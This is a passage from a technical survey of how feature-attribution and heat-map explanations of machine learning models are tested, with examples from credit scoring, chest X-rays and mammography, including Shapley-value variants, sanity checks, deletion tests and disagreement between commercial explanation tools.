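If the applicant pays the cards down to 50%, they gain 10 points under the steady model, lose 20 under the model with a dip, and gain nothing under the model with a plateau. A notice that named card use would be accurate in all three cases, because card use lowered the applicant's score by 40 points relative to the comparison, but it would be good advice only under the steady model.

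FinRegLab describes restricting the model so that higher card use never raises the score. This rules out the dip but not the plateau, and under the model with a plateau, the applicant could halve their card use without gaining a point.

### Accurate in one place, wrong in another

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods, including LIME, a common SHAP estimator, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, all amount to fitting a simple model to the complex one around a particular input. The methods differ in how they measure the error of the fit and in which surrounding inputs (the neighbourhood) they use. For example, LIME and SHAP switch features on and off, while a plain gradient reflects only tiny changes to the input.

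Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in another, where d is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model could achieve across all inputs. This follows because the explanation is itself a simple model, so its error must be at least d at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood containing that input.

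For example, the straight line that approximates Model B between 0 and 1 with the smallest maximum error is x + 0.375, which is 0.375 too high at both ends and 0.375 too low at the peak. The line that follows the gradient at the input is exact only near x = 1, and it gives 3 at the baseline, where the true output is 0. The line that starts at the baseline output and has the slope implied by Integrated Gradients is exact at both ends but 0.75 too low at the peak.

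The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may be far from any realistic applicant. But it does mean that nobody can call an explanation accurate without specifying which changes it is supposed to cover. Test results also depend on which changes the test makes, so a developer who chooses the test can partly determine which method does best. Han and colleagues trained neural networks on two datasets, one of them containing 9,871 applications for home equity credit, and changed the features that each method ranked as unimportant. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the researchers replaced those features with zero, but plain gradients and a smoothed version of them did best when the researchers added random noise.

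Neither theorem covers Grad-CAM. It is not complete, because it discards the negative part of the map, and Han and colleagues list it among the methods that do not fit their framework. These proofs therefore leave open whether Grad-CAM is reliable.

### Credit for a feature the model does not use

To calculate Shapley values, the software has to fill in values for the features it has not yet revealed. The conditional version uses values typical of people who share the known features. The marginal version, also called interventional, draws values from everybody, regardless of the known features. The two versions agree only when the features are independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

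Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that uses x₁ and ignores x₂, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Both features are 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half. For somebody with a 1, the expected predictions and attributions are:

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
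| Only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Attribution of x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

In the conditional version, knowing x₂ also means knowing x₁, so x₂, the unused copy, gets half the credit. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake because they think an attribution should measure the effect of changing the model's inputs, and changing x₂ has no effect.

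The problem also occurs in real data. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. They point out that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it was sensitive to a feature its developers had left out.

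The marginal version has a different weakness. To fill in the third row of the table, the software has to run the model for a person with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and no such person exists. A second model that uses x₂ and ignores x₁ gives every real person the same score as the first, but the marginal version moves all the attribution from x₁ to x₂. Two lenders using these models would make the same decision on every applicant but give different reasons for refusals.

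*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats both weaknesses as serious. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a model on loans from the LendingClub platform and let hypothetical applicants change their highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when applicants followed the marginal version's rankings. This test favours the marginal version almost by design, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value equals the applicant's gain from moving that feature to the average. In a second test, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional version found more of those 40.

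For an adverse action notice, the marginal version seems the better choice, because a copy that the model ignores is not a factor the lender considered or scored. Someone looking for hidden discrimination might prefer the conditional version. Chen and colleagues note that it can reveal when a model's inputs are proxies for a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover the conditional version.

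The dispute continues. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) argues that correlated features cause the same difficulty for many other explanation methods. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) acknowledges the problem of unused features but still mainly uses the conditional version. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

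Correlated features also make rankings change when a developer retrains a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of such features cannot be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) at once. In their credit example, income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information, so retraining with a different random seed can change which one the model mainly relies on. A faithful ranking must then switch their order, which makes it unstable. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer, and they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models, which produces ties between interchangeable features.

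This affects adverse action notices less than they suggest, because their rankings describe how important a feature is to a model overall, whereas a notice concerns one applicant. The lender also has to explain the model that refused that applicant. If retraining the model would have changed the reason, the old and new reasons can both be accurate. Averaging over 25 models would repeat the mistake of explaining an imitation, unless the lender also averages their scores to make its decisions.

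### Direct questions and simple models

To learn about a complex model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. This can work better than a sophisticated attribution method. In the one-feature example, a single run at x = 1.1 is enough to tell Model A from Model B. A lender could also rerun a refused application with card use at 50%, but would get the answer to only one question from each run.

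The theorem does not apply to linear models, because changing a feature by a given amount has the same effect whatever the feature's value. Anyone who knows that a model is linear can find the effect per unit by dividing the feature's attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) extends the theory to models that are neither linear nor completely unrestricted. It defines an explanation as informative if it lets the recipient rule out some way the model might treat other cases that the prediction alone does not rule out. Whether an explanation is informative depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. Marginal SHAP values are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree, but informative if the recipient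 also knows a limit on the tree's depth, which is the number of successive yes-or-no tests it can apply. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if there is a limit on how large the gradient can be and how fast it can change.

The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If features such as income are continuous, other applicants almost never share a value exactly. A deep enough tree can therefore treat any finite group of them in any way and still produce the same SHAP values for this applicant. The result holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help.

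The result holds even for models that just add up one curve per feature, if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged. Such models are known as easy to interpret, and a reader who saw the whole curves could follow the calculation, but each SHAP value describes only one point on one curve.

Statements about what would have changed the decision, which the CJEU suggested could be enough, have a similar problem. If a lender names one altered application that would have passed, such as one with lower card use, the applicant learns the outcome for that application only. By the time they have reduced their card use to that level, their income and credit history will have changed a little too. In a jagged model, where very similar applications can get different results, these small changes could reverse the outcome. Naming the closest application that would have passed is informative for any of these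 models, because it implies that the lender would have refused everything closer. However, Günther and colleagues note that practical software searches for a close alternative but doesn't guarantee finding the closest.

These results set a strict standard, under which an explanation is uninformative if the recipient can't rule anything out with certainty. Such an explanation might still make some conclusions more likely, but Günther and colleagues leave that possibility for future work. Real lending models may also be much smoother than the proofs allow. On the other hand, even a limit of 1,000 successive tests counts as a limit, so an explanation can be informative in this sense and have almost no practical value. The paper covers tabular data, not images.

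Günther and colleagues suggest giving people information about the model's complexity along with the explanation. For example, a lender could report the −40 for card use and add that each reduction of 10 percentage points, down to 20%, will raise the score by at least 5 points if nothing else changes. An applicant could act on that, but the promise would be true for only the steady one of the three card-use models.

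## Computer tests of heat maps on medical images

The proofs don't settle whether Grad-CAM and many other heat maps describe a deep network correctly, so researchers run experiments. They scramble the network, remove the highlighted parts of an image, compare the map with a radiologist's outline, or make the map again with a different network. One group ran several of these tests on eight methods using chest X-rays, and no method passed them all. The best method also differs from test to test, and a map that fails a test is not always wrong.

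### Scrambling the network

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image, and drew the map again at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorise the labels of more than 95% of its training images but can only guess the labels of new ones. If a method draws much the same map for the original network and the randomised or retrained one, the map can't be showing what the original learned.

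Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together. Their maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a network. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird" even when it doesn't depend on what the network learned.

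In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of the bird stayed visible after the team scrambled several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions changed almost at once. A developer who displays only absolute values therefore hides the signs, the part of the map that depends most on the network.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that sometimes the correct map should not change. Many of the test photographs show a single object in the centre, and an untrained network may respond to that object because there is little else in the picture. They therefore put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one that belonged to a chosen group. Guided Backprop passed on this task because it highlighted both pictures for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained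 one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test gives higher scores to maps that change more. Random noise changes the most, so a method that coloured pixels at random would score very well. Scrambling from the top also leaves the early layers intact until the end. If those layers ignore a patch of grass, an accurate map will leave the grass blank before and after the later layers are scrambled, which lowers its score. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can't rank methods and should not be the only reason for choosing or rejecting one.

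The results on X-rays support their caution. For *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, trained networks to detect pneumonia and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). They used a different pass mark, under which the map from the fully scrambled network had to resemble the original map less than the maps of two randomly chosen images resembled each other. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed in 2018, passed on both diseases. Plain gradients, which had passed then, failed on pneumothorax. In all, five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia.

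Failing the test is therefore a reason to be suspicious of a map, but passing it shows only that the map depends on the network in some way. Some medical papers conclude more from a pass. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* scrambled three networks, found that the Grad-CAM maps changed, and concluded that the maps give reliable insight into the features behind each diagnosis. But Grad-CAM can pass this test and still colour a region that adds nothing to the score, as Draelos and Carin showed.

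### Removing the highlighted regions

Deletion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. The computer divides the image into patches, removes them from brightest to dimmest on the map, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop quickly, because the patches that matter most are removed first. Insertion tests start with an empty image and restore the brightest patches first, so confidence should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

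Suppose an image has three patches, A, B and C, and the network is 90% confident that the image shows cancer. One heat map ranks the patches A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A.

| Patches removed | None | One | Two | All three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map (A, then B, then C) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Second map (C, then B, then A) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

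The usual score is the area under the confidence curve, which is close to the average in the last column. The first map does better because its score is lower.

The difficult step is removing a patch. If the computer paints the patch black, the network receives an image unlike anything in its training data. Its confidence may then fall because of the black square rather than what the square covers.

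Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this matters for their breast MRI classifier. They covered patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which needs no substitute because it stops a vision transformer from using the patch at all. The table gives the deletion scores for three methods. One of them, Gradient Attention Rollout, combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights. The first row shows the results of removing patches in random order.

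| Order of removal (lower is better) | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All three methods clearly beat chance when the team removed patches with attention masking, but they looked about as good as chance when it used black squares. A developer who tested only with black squares could have concluded that all the maps were worthless. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also swapped places at the top of the ranking when the removal method changed, but the differences were tiny and the confidence intervals overlapped. The classifier had three categories to choose from and was right only 57% of the time, and the ranking might differ for a better one.

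Poolpol's team also found that Grad-CAM did well partly because its maps show what counted towards a particular diagnosis, whereas maps of attention weights show what the network drew on for any diagnosis. When the team averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three categories to make the comparison fair, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for deletion in random order.

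Deletion and scrambling tests can give opposite results for the same method. Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test on photographs, replacing regions with a blurred copy. Guided Backprop clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than both when the network is scrambled. This may be because gradient maps are noisy, which helps them change under scrambling but makes them worse at picking out the regions that matter.

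Another way to test faithfulness is to alter an image slightly and see whether the map and the prediction change together. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, did this with seven methods on 191,229 chest X-rays. The highest correlation they found between the two changes was 0.25, where 1 would mean that the map changed exactly when the prediction did. In a commercial vendor's research prototype, subtle alterations lowered the AUC by 8.6% without affecting the heat map, so a doctor would have seen the same map beside a less accurate result. Two radiologists who tried to pick out the altered X-rays were right less than 44.8% of the time.

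### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Many medical studies check whether the heat map covers the disease. Arun and colleagues scored this by treating the brightness of each pixel in the map as a prediction that the pixel lies inside the radiologist's outline. The score (the area under the precision-recall curve) is 1 if every pixel inside the outline is brighter than every pixel outside it. For comparison, they trained one network to draw outlines of pneumothorax and another to draw boxes around pneumonia. They also made an "average mask" for each disease by averaging all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation images. This mask is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about the patient being examined.

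| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight heat maps | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best of the eight heat maps | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method that significantly beat the average mask on either disease. But it failed the scrambling test on both diseases, so the map that agreed best with the radiologists was one of the least sensitive to what the network had learned. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image, agreed better with the radiologists' boxes when the network's weights were random than when they were trained.

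These results are a strong argument against using a heat map to locate disease. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network specifically for that task.

A low score is easier to interpret if we know how well people would do. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* summarises an October 2022 study by Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and others, which tested seven heat-map methods on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined the findings as a reference, and the researchers compared the heat maps and three other radiologists' outlines with it. One measure was overlap, which is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The other was whether the brightest point of the heat map, or a single point chosen by the radiologist, fell inside the reference outline.

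Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. In the results the team first posted, its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than the radiologists', and its brightest point landed inside the outline 29% less often than the radiologists' did. The overlap gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76%. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which makes sense because it stretches a grid of 14 by 14 cells over an image often 2,000 pixels wide. On two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), it overlapped the reference better than the radiologists did. Outlining is imprecise even for experts, whose best average overlap for any finding was 0.72.

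The network recognised pacemakers, tubes and other devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of its heat map fell on the device in only 36% of cases.

### Two reasons for a poor overlap

When a heat map misses the disease, the map may be wrong about what the network used, or the network may really have used something else, such as a side label. The explanation is at fault in the first case and the network in the second, so the two cases call for opposite responses.

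| | Network uses the disease | Network uses something else |
|---|---|---|
| Map is faithful | Good overlap | Poor overlap, which exposes the problem |
| Map is unfaithful | Usually poor overlap, which discredits a sound network | Either, and a good overlap hides the problem |

Saporta's team acknowledge that their experiment can't tell these cases apart. For the medical devices, Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to mark a thin tube, or the network may have relied on other signs that a patient had one. Arun and colleagues make a similar point about pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube, much of which lies outside the outlined area.

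A good overlap is no easier to interpret. In the brain tumour study by Akter and colleagues, the modified training raised the share of the map's total brightness that lay inside the tumour from 11% to 18%. Only two faithfulness scores changed. Deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 and insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but neither change was larger than the typical variation between the five groups of patients on which the team tested the models. The safest reading is that the maps moved towards the tumours and their faithfulness did not measurably change. For pituitary tumours, the original network was right about 95% of the time, although the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour in only 7% of cases.

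Researchers have to test the network as well as the map to tell the two faults apart. Ahmed Jaheen did this in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, using 1,345 mammograms with cancer. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, so it can hide them. Jaheen trained three types of network to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and counted a hit if the brightest point of the map was within 5 mm of the cancer. Grad-CAM hit 44% of the cancers in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts. Points chosen at random would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts than in other breasts, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

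Much of the gap between dense and other breasts came from differences between the cancers. In dense breasts, 59% of the lesions were calcifications (clusters of tiny specks of calcium), compared with 32% in other breasts, and the maps were worse at locating calcifications than solid lumps. Adjusting for this and other differences, such as lesion size and breast size, shrank the gap from 14 to about 8 hits per 100 cancers, and it was no longer statistically significant once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests. But the adjustment may remove part of the real effect of density, because dense tissue may hide lumps, so that doctors find mainly calcifications.

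Jaheen then checked the maps for faithfulness by replacing up to 20% of the pixels in the breast with values interpolated from their neighbours. In 94% to 99% of the mammograms, depending on the method and the network, the score fell further when he started with the brightest pixels on the map than when he started with the dimmest. This is a weak test, because a map can pass while ranking many pixels wrongly, but the result suggests that the maps reflected the networks to some degree.

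In the most informative test, which used no heat map, Jaheen filled in the cancer with surrounding tissue and compared the drop in the score with the drop after filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere. The networks relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, even after adjustment. So the maps probably landed on the cancer less often in dense breasts partly because the networks used it less, which is the second kind of fault. A hospital could not fix that fault by finding a better heat map.

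Some newer papers report several of these measures together. For 47 patients, *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* compares the heat map's brightness inside the lesion with the lesion's share of the image, and also reports deletion, insertion and scrambling tests. It warns that good results would not prove the maps identify clinically meaningful structures.

### Repeating the test with another network

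A developer often has several networks that are about equally accurate, perhaps from training the same design twice with different random starting points. Arun and colleagues compared the heat maps of such pairs, and also those of two different designs, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no shared structure, and required at least 0.5. For pneumothorax, two trained copies of InceptionV3 scored 0.64 with XRAI maps and 0.18 with SmoothGrad maps. Two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.98.

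The table combines their four criteria. Each entry is the number of diseases, out of two, on which the method passed.

| Method | Beats the average mask | Changes when scrambled | Similar after retraining | Similar across designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
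| Grad-CAM | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided Backprop | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| XRAI | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) extended the approach to X-rays of the arm and hand and reached the conclusion in its title.

The last two columns deserve less weight than the others. Like retrained credit models, two equally accurate networks can use different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps don't have to agree, but consider some agreement desirable. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma in retinal photographs, interprets similar numbers differently. For two of its designs, the typical correlation between the maps of retrained copies was between 0 and 0.25. It describes the design whose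 maps agreed most as the least sensitive to changes in the model, which implies that high agreement can be a weakness.

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), Elangovan and Ting took three networks already trained on ordinary photographs and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five categories, including tuberculosis and COVID-19. The first phase of this training adjusted only the final part of each network, and the second adjusted earlier layers too. They drew heat maps near the end of each phase and measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. By the end, each network had an AUC above 0.99.

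The heat maps came from two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each cell of a feature map by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, while Grad-CAM++ weights whole feature maps using a more elaborate formula than Grad-CAM's.

| Overlap between the two phases | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. The ranking changes almost entirely because of InceptionV3, whose overlap for COVID-19 images fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. DenseNet201's figures are nearly the same with both methods. A company could report whichever figure looked better, and Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the method.

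Their evidence supports this narrow point well, although they tested only two methods. It is less informative about which network is preferable. The second phase of training raised the AUC of all three networks from about 0.97 to at least 0.99, so they had presumably learned to use the images differently. A faithful map should show such a change, so a high overlap could mean that a method failed to show it.

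### Finding shortcuts

Developers can use heat maps to find possible problems to check, even if they don't fully trust the maps. The best example is in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many of these groups had trained their networks on positive images from one source and negative images from another, an extreme version of the imbalance between hospitals in Zech's pneumonia study. DeGrave's team trained networks the same way, using 408 positive images collected from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative images from an American hospital. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

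Heat maps suggested why, since they sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the image's edges, the side markers (left or right) and arrows added to the image. The team tested this by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted toward the image the marker came from, by significantly more than when the team swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

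The proof here comes from the swaps, and the maps helped by suggesting what to swap. DeGrave and colleagues go further and call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. Their best argument is that testing on outside data can miss a shortcut that also works on that data. For example, their networks could recognise a patient's sex in both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still do well on the outside images.

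However, a heat map can't point to a shortcut that has no location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network can detect COVID-19 from the contrast and sharpness of the whole image, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings. A heat map of such a network must still highlight some part of the image, and if that part were the lungs, the network would look sound.

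Developers also may not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in images. In one case, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate the stage of bone development. They also used a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts. To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images from other categories and checked that the network switched to the category paired with the shortcut more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal networks that switched less than 10% of the time.

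They then tried plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. The maps revealed the tag and the stripes to someone who already suspected them and examined an image that contained them. They were less effective for the blur. On images without the shortcut, the maps could not conclusively distinguish the faulty networks from the normal ones. The maps also raised false alarms, making normal networks appear to rely on a shortcut they did not use.

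The team checked these results with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants judged whether a network that identified dog breeds was ready to use. No type of explanation, including SmoothGrad maps, effectively helped participants who had received no warning about possible shortcuts. The only type that helped those who had received a warning measures how much a network relies on a concept the user names, and it helped only with visible shortcuts.

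*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. The test on images without the shortcut is also harder than most real cases. Every X-ray that carries a side marker gives a developer the chance to notice it on the map, which is how DeGrave's team could find theirs. But unlike a doctor with a single heat map, the team also knew from the results from Spain that something was wrong, and from earlier work on pneumonia that text on an X-ray was a likely cause.

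## Computer tests of explanations for credit models

In a test of nine explanation tools on real credit records, the tools based on SHAP usually found features that mattered to the model's prediction. Those based on LIME did little better than chance when the model was complex. Even good tools often gave different reasons for the same refusal, and there is no agreed way to decide which explanation is right. A lender can therefore choose which one of several defensible explanations the applicant sees.

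### Nine tools and 3,000 refused applicants

FinRegLab (2022) and researchers at Stanford's business school released the first results of the test in April 2022. The updated report is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). The team trained four models on US credit bureau records of people who had applied for a credit card, to predict who would seriously default within two years. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features. Two complex ones, a model made of decision trees and a larger neural network, used all 652. (A logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.)

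Five technology companies ran their commercial tools on these models, and the team added four open-source versions. Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. The team picked 3,000 applicants who had more than a 10% chance of defaulting, according to the decision-tree model, and treated them as refused. Each tool had to name the four features most responsible for each refusal.

The team then ran two tests of whether those features mattered. First, it looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the match too. Second, it changed the four features, where possible in the applicant's favour, and recalculated the predicted risk of default. It repeated both tests with four features picked at random. The table gives the averages, and lower is better in every column.

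| Source of the four features | Matches approved, complex models | Change in risk, complex models | Matches approved, logistic regression | Change in risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by signed value (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

The other two SHAP tools ranked features by absolute value, and on the complex models they did worse than the four in the table. Ranking this way does not show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, so the tools can list a feature that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal.

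A tool can pass the matching test after naming the wrong feature if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. Suppose the model uses late payments on bank cards, and a tool wrongly names late payments on store cards. People who are late on one are often late on the other, so the model would probably refuse the matches too, and the tool would pass. To address this, Blattner's team compared changing the named features with changing the features most closely correlated with them. On the complex models, changing the features named by the signed SHAP tools lowered the risk by more in every comparison. For the LIME tools, this was true only 56% of the time.

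LIME did better than SHAP at finding features that moved the logistic regression's predictions, probably because LIME's linear approximation works well when the model is already nearly linear. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from a company that took part, calls Shapley's mathematics the only defensible way to explain machine learning models and says no other approach performed better in the study. That is true of the matching test, but a LIME tool came first when the team changed the features in the logistic regression.

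Changing the features named by even the good tools moved the complex models' predictions only a little. When the team changed all four features named by a signed SHAP tool, an average of 13% of the refused applicants qualified. This low figure isn't entirely due to the tool, because some applicants were far from the cut-off and a model with 652 features gives most features little weight. But if 87% of the refused applicants would still be refused, it is hard to call four individual features the principal reasons. Grouping related features, as lenders usually do, should help. The team couldn't test the grouped reasons that lenders print in their notices, because the credit bureau required it to hide some feature names from the companies.

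Companies also had to suggest changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. On average, their suggestions worked for 80% of applicants under the logistic regression and 36% under the decision-tree model. One tool reached 98% on the decision-tree model, but only by changing an average of 235 features per person. For a typical applicant under either complex model, only one of the four features that a company had named as reasons for refusal also appeared in its suggested changes, and for over a third of applicants none did. So a tool can be good at finding the reasons for a refusal and still give the applicant little useful advice.

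Blattner and colleagues could compare the tools with each other and with chance, but they could not tell whether any tool had found the most important features, because they had no correct answers to check against.

### How often the tools agreed

One might expect tools that work well to give similar answers. The table shows the average number of features, out of four, that two tools had in common. In the second and third columns, features in the same group count as the same.

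| | Same feature | Same kind of information | Same type of loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, signed SHAP | 2.38 | 2.71 | 3.17 |
| Complex models, signed SHAP | 1.79 | 2.25 | 3.10 |
| Complex models, LIME | 0.31 | 1.51 | 2.41 |

Blattner and colleagues conclude that grouping resolves most of the disagreement between good tools on complex models. Their figures support this only for the last column, which has four groups: mortgages, home equity credit lines, credit cards, and everything else. An applicant would learn almost nothing from a notice that gave "credit cards" as a reason. The second column uses groups closer to the reasons a lender might put in a notice, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, and this grouping removes only about a fifth of the disagreement. Some of the remaining disagreement may be harmless, because the features that two signed SHAP tools selected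 were much more closely correlated than random pairs (45 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 17).

The logistic regression result may be more surprising, because anyone can read that model's weights. Four tools using the same basic method still disagreed on more than a third of the reasons. The tools differed in their details; one company, for example, considered only continuous features that always pushed the risk in the same direction.

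The reasons an applicant would get also depended on which model the lender used. The two complex models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.871 and 0.860, but only 30% of the features that the signed SHAP tools named were the same for both. As with retrained models, the lists could differ even if each was faithful to its own model.

### What practitioners do when methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They cared whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. Few cared whether the scores matched, because different methods use different scales.

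From these interviews the team developed six measures of agreement. An invented example shows how much they can differ.

| Place | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card use (against) | Late payments (against) |
| 2 | Late payments (against) | Card use (against) |
| 3 | Length of history (against) | Length of history (against) |
| 4 | Income (against) | Income (in favour) |

Both lists contain the same four features, so feature agreement is 1. Two features have the same rank in both lists, which makes rank agreement 0.5. Sign agreement is 0.75 because the methods agree on the direction of three features. Only length of history has the same rank and direction, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The other two measures compare the order of any chosen set of features. For these four, the rank correlation is 0.8, and five of the six pairs are in the same order. A company could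 report the 1 to support a claim that its explanations are consistent, and a critic could report the 0.25 to dispute it.

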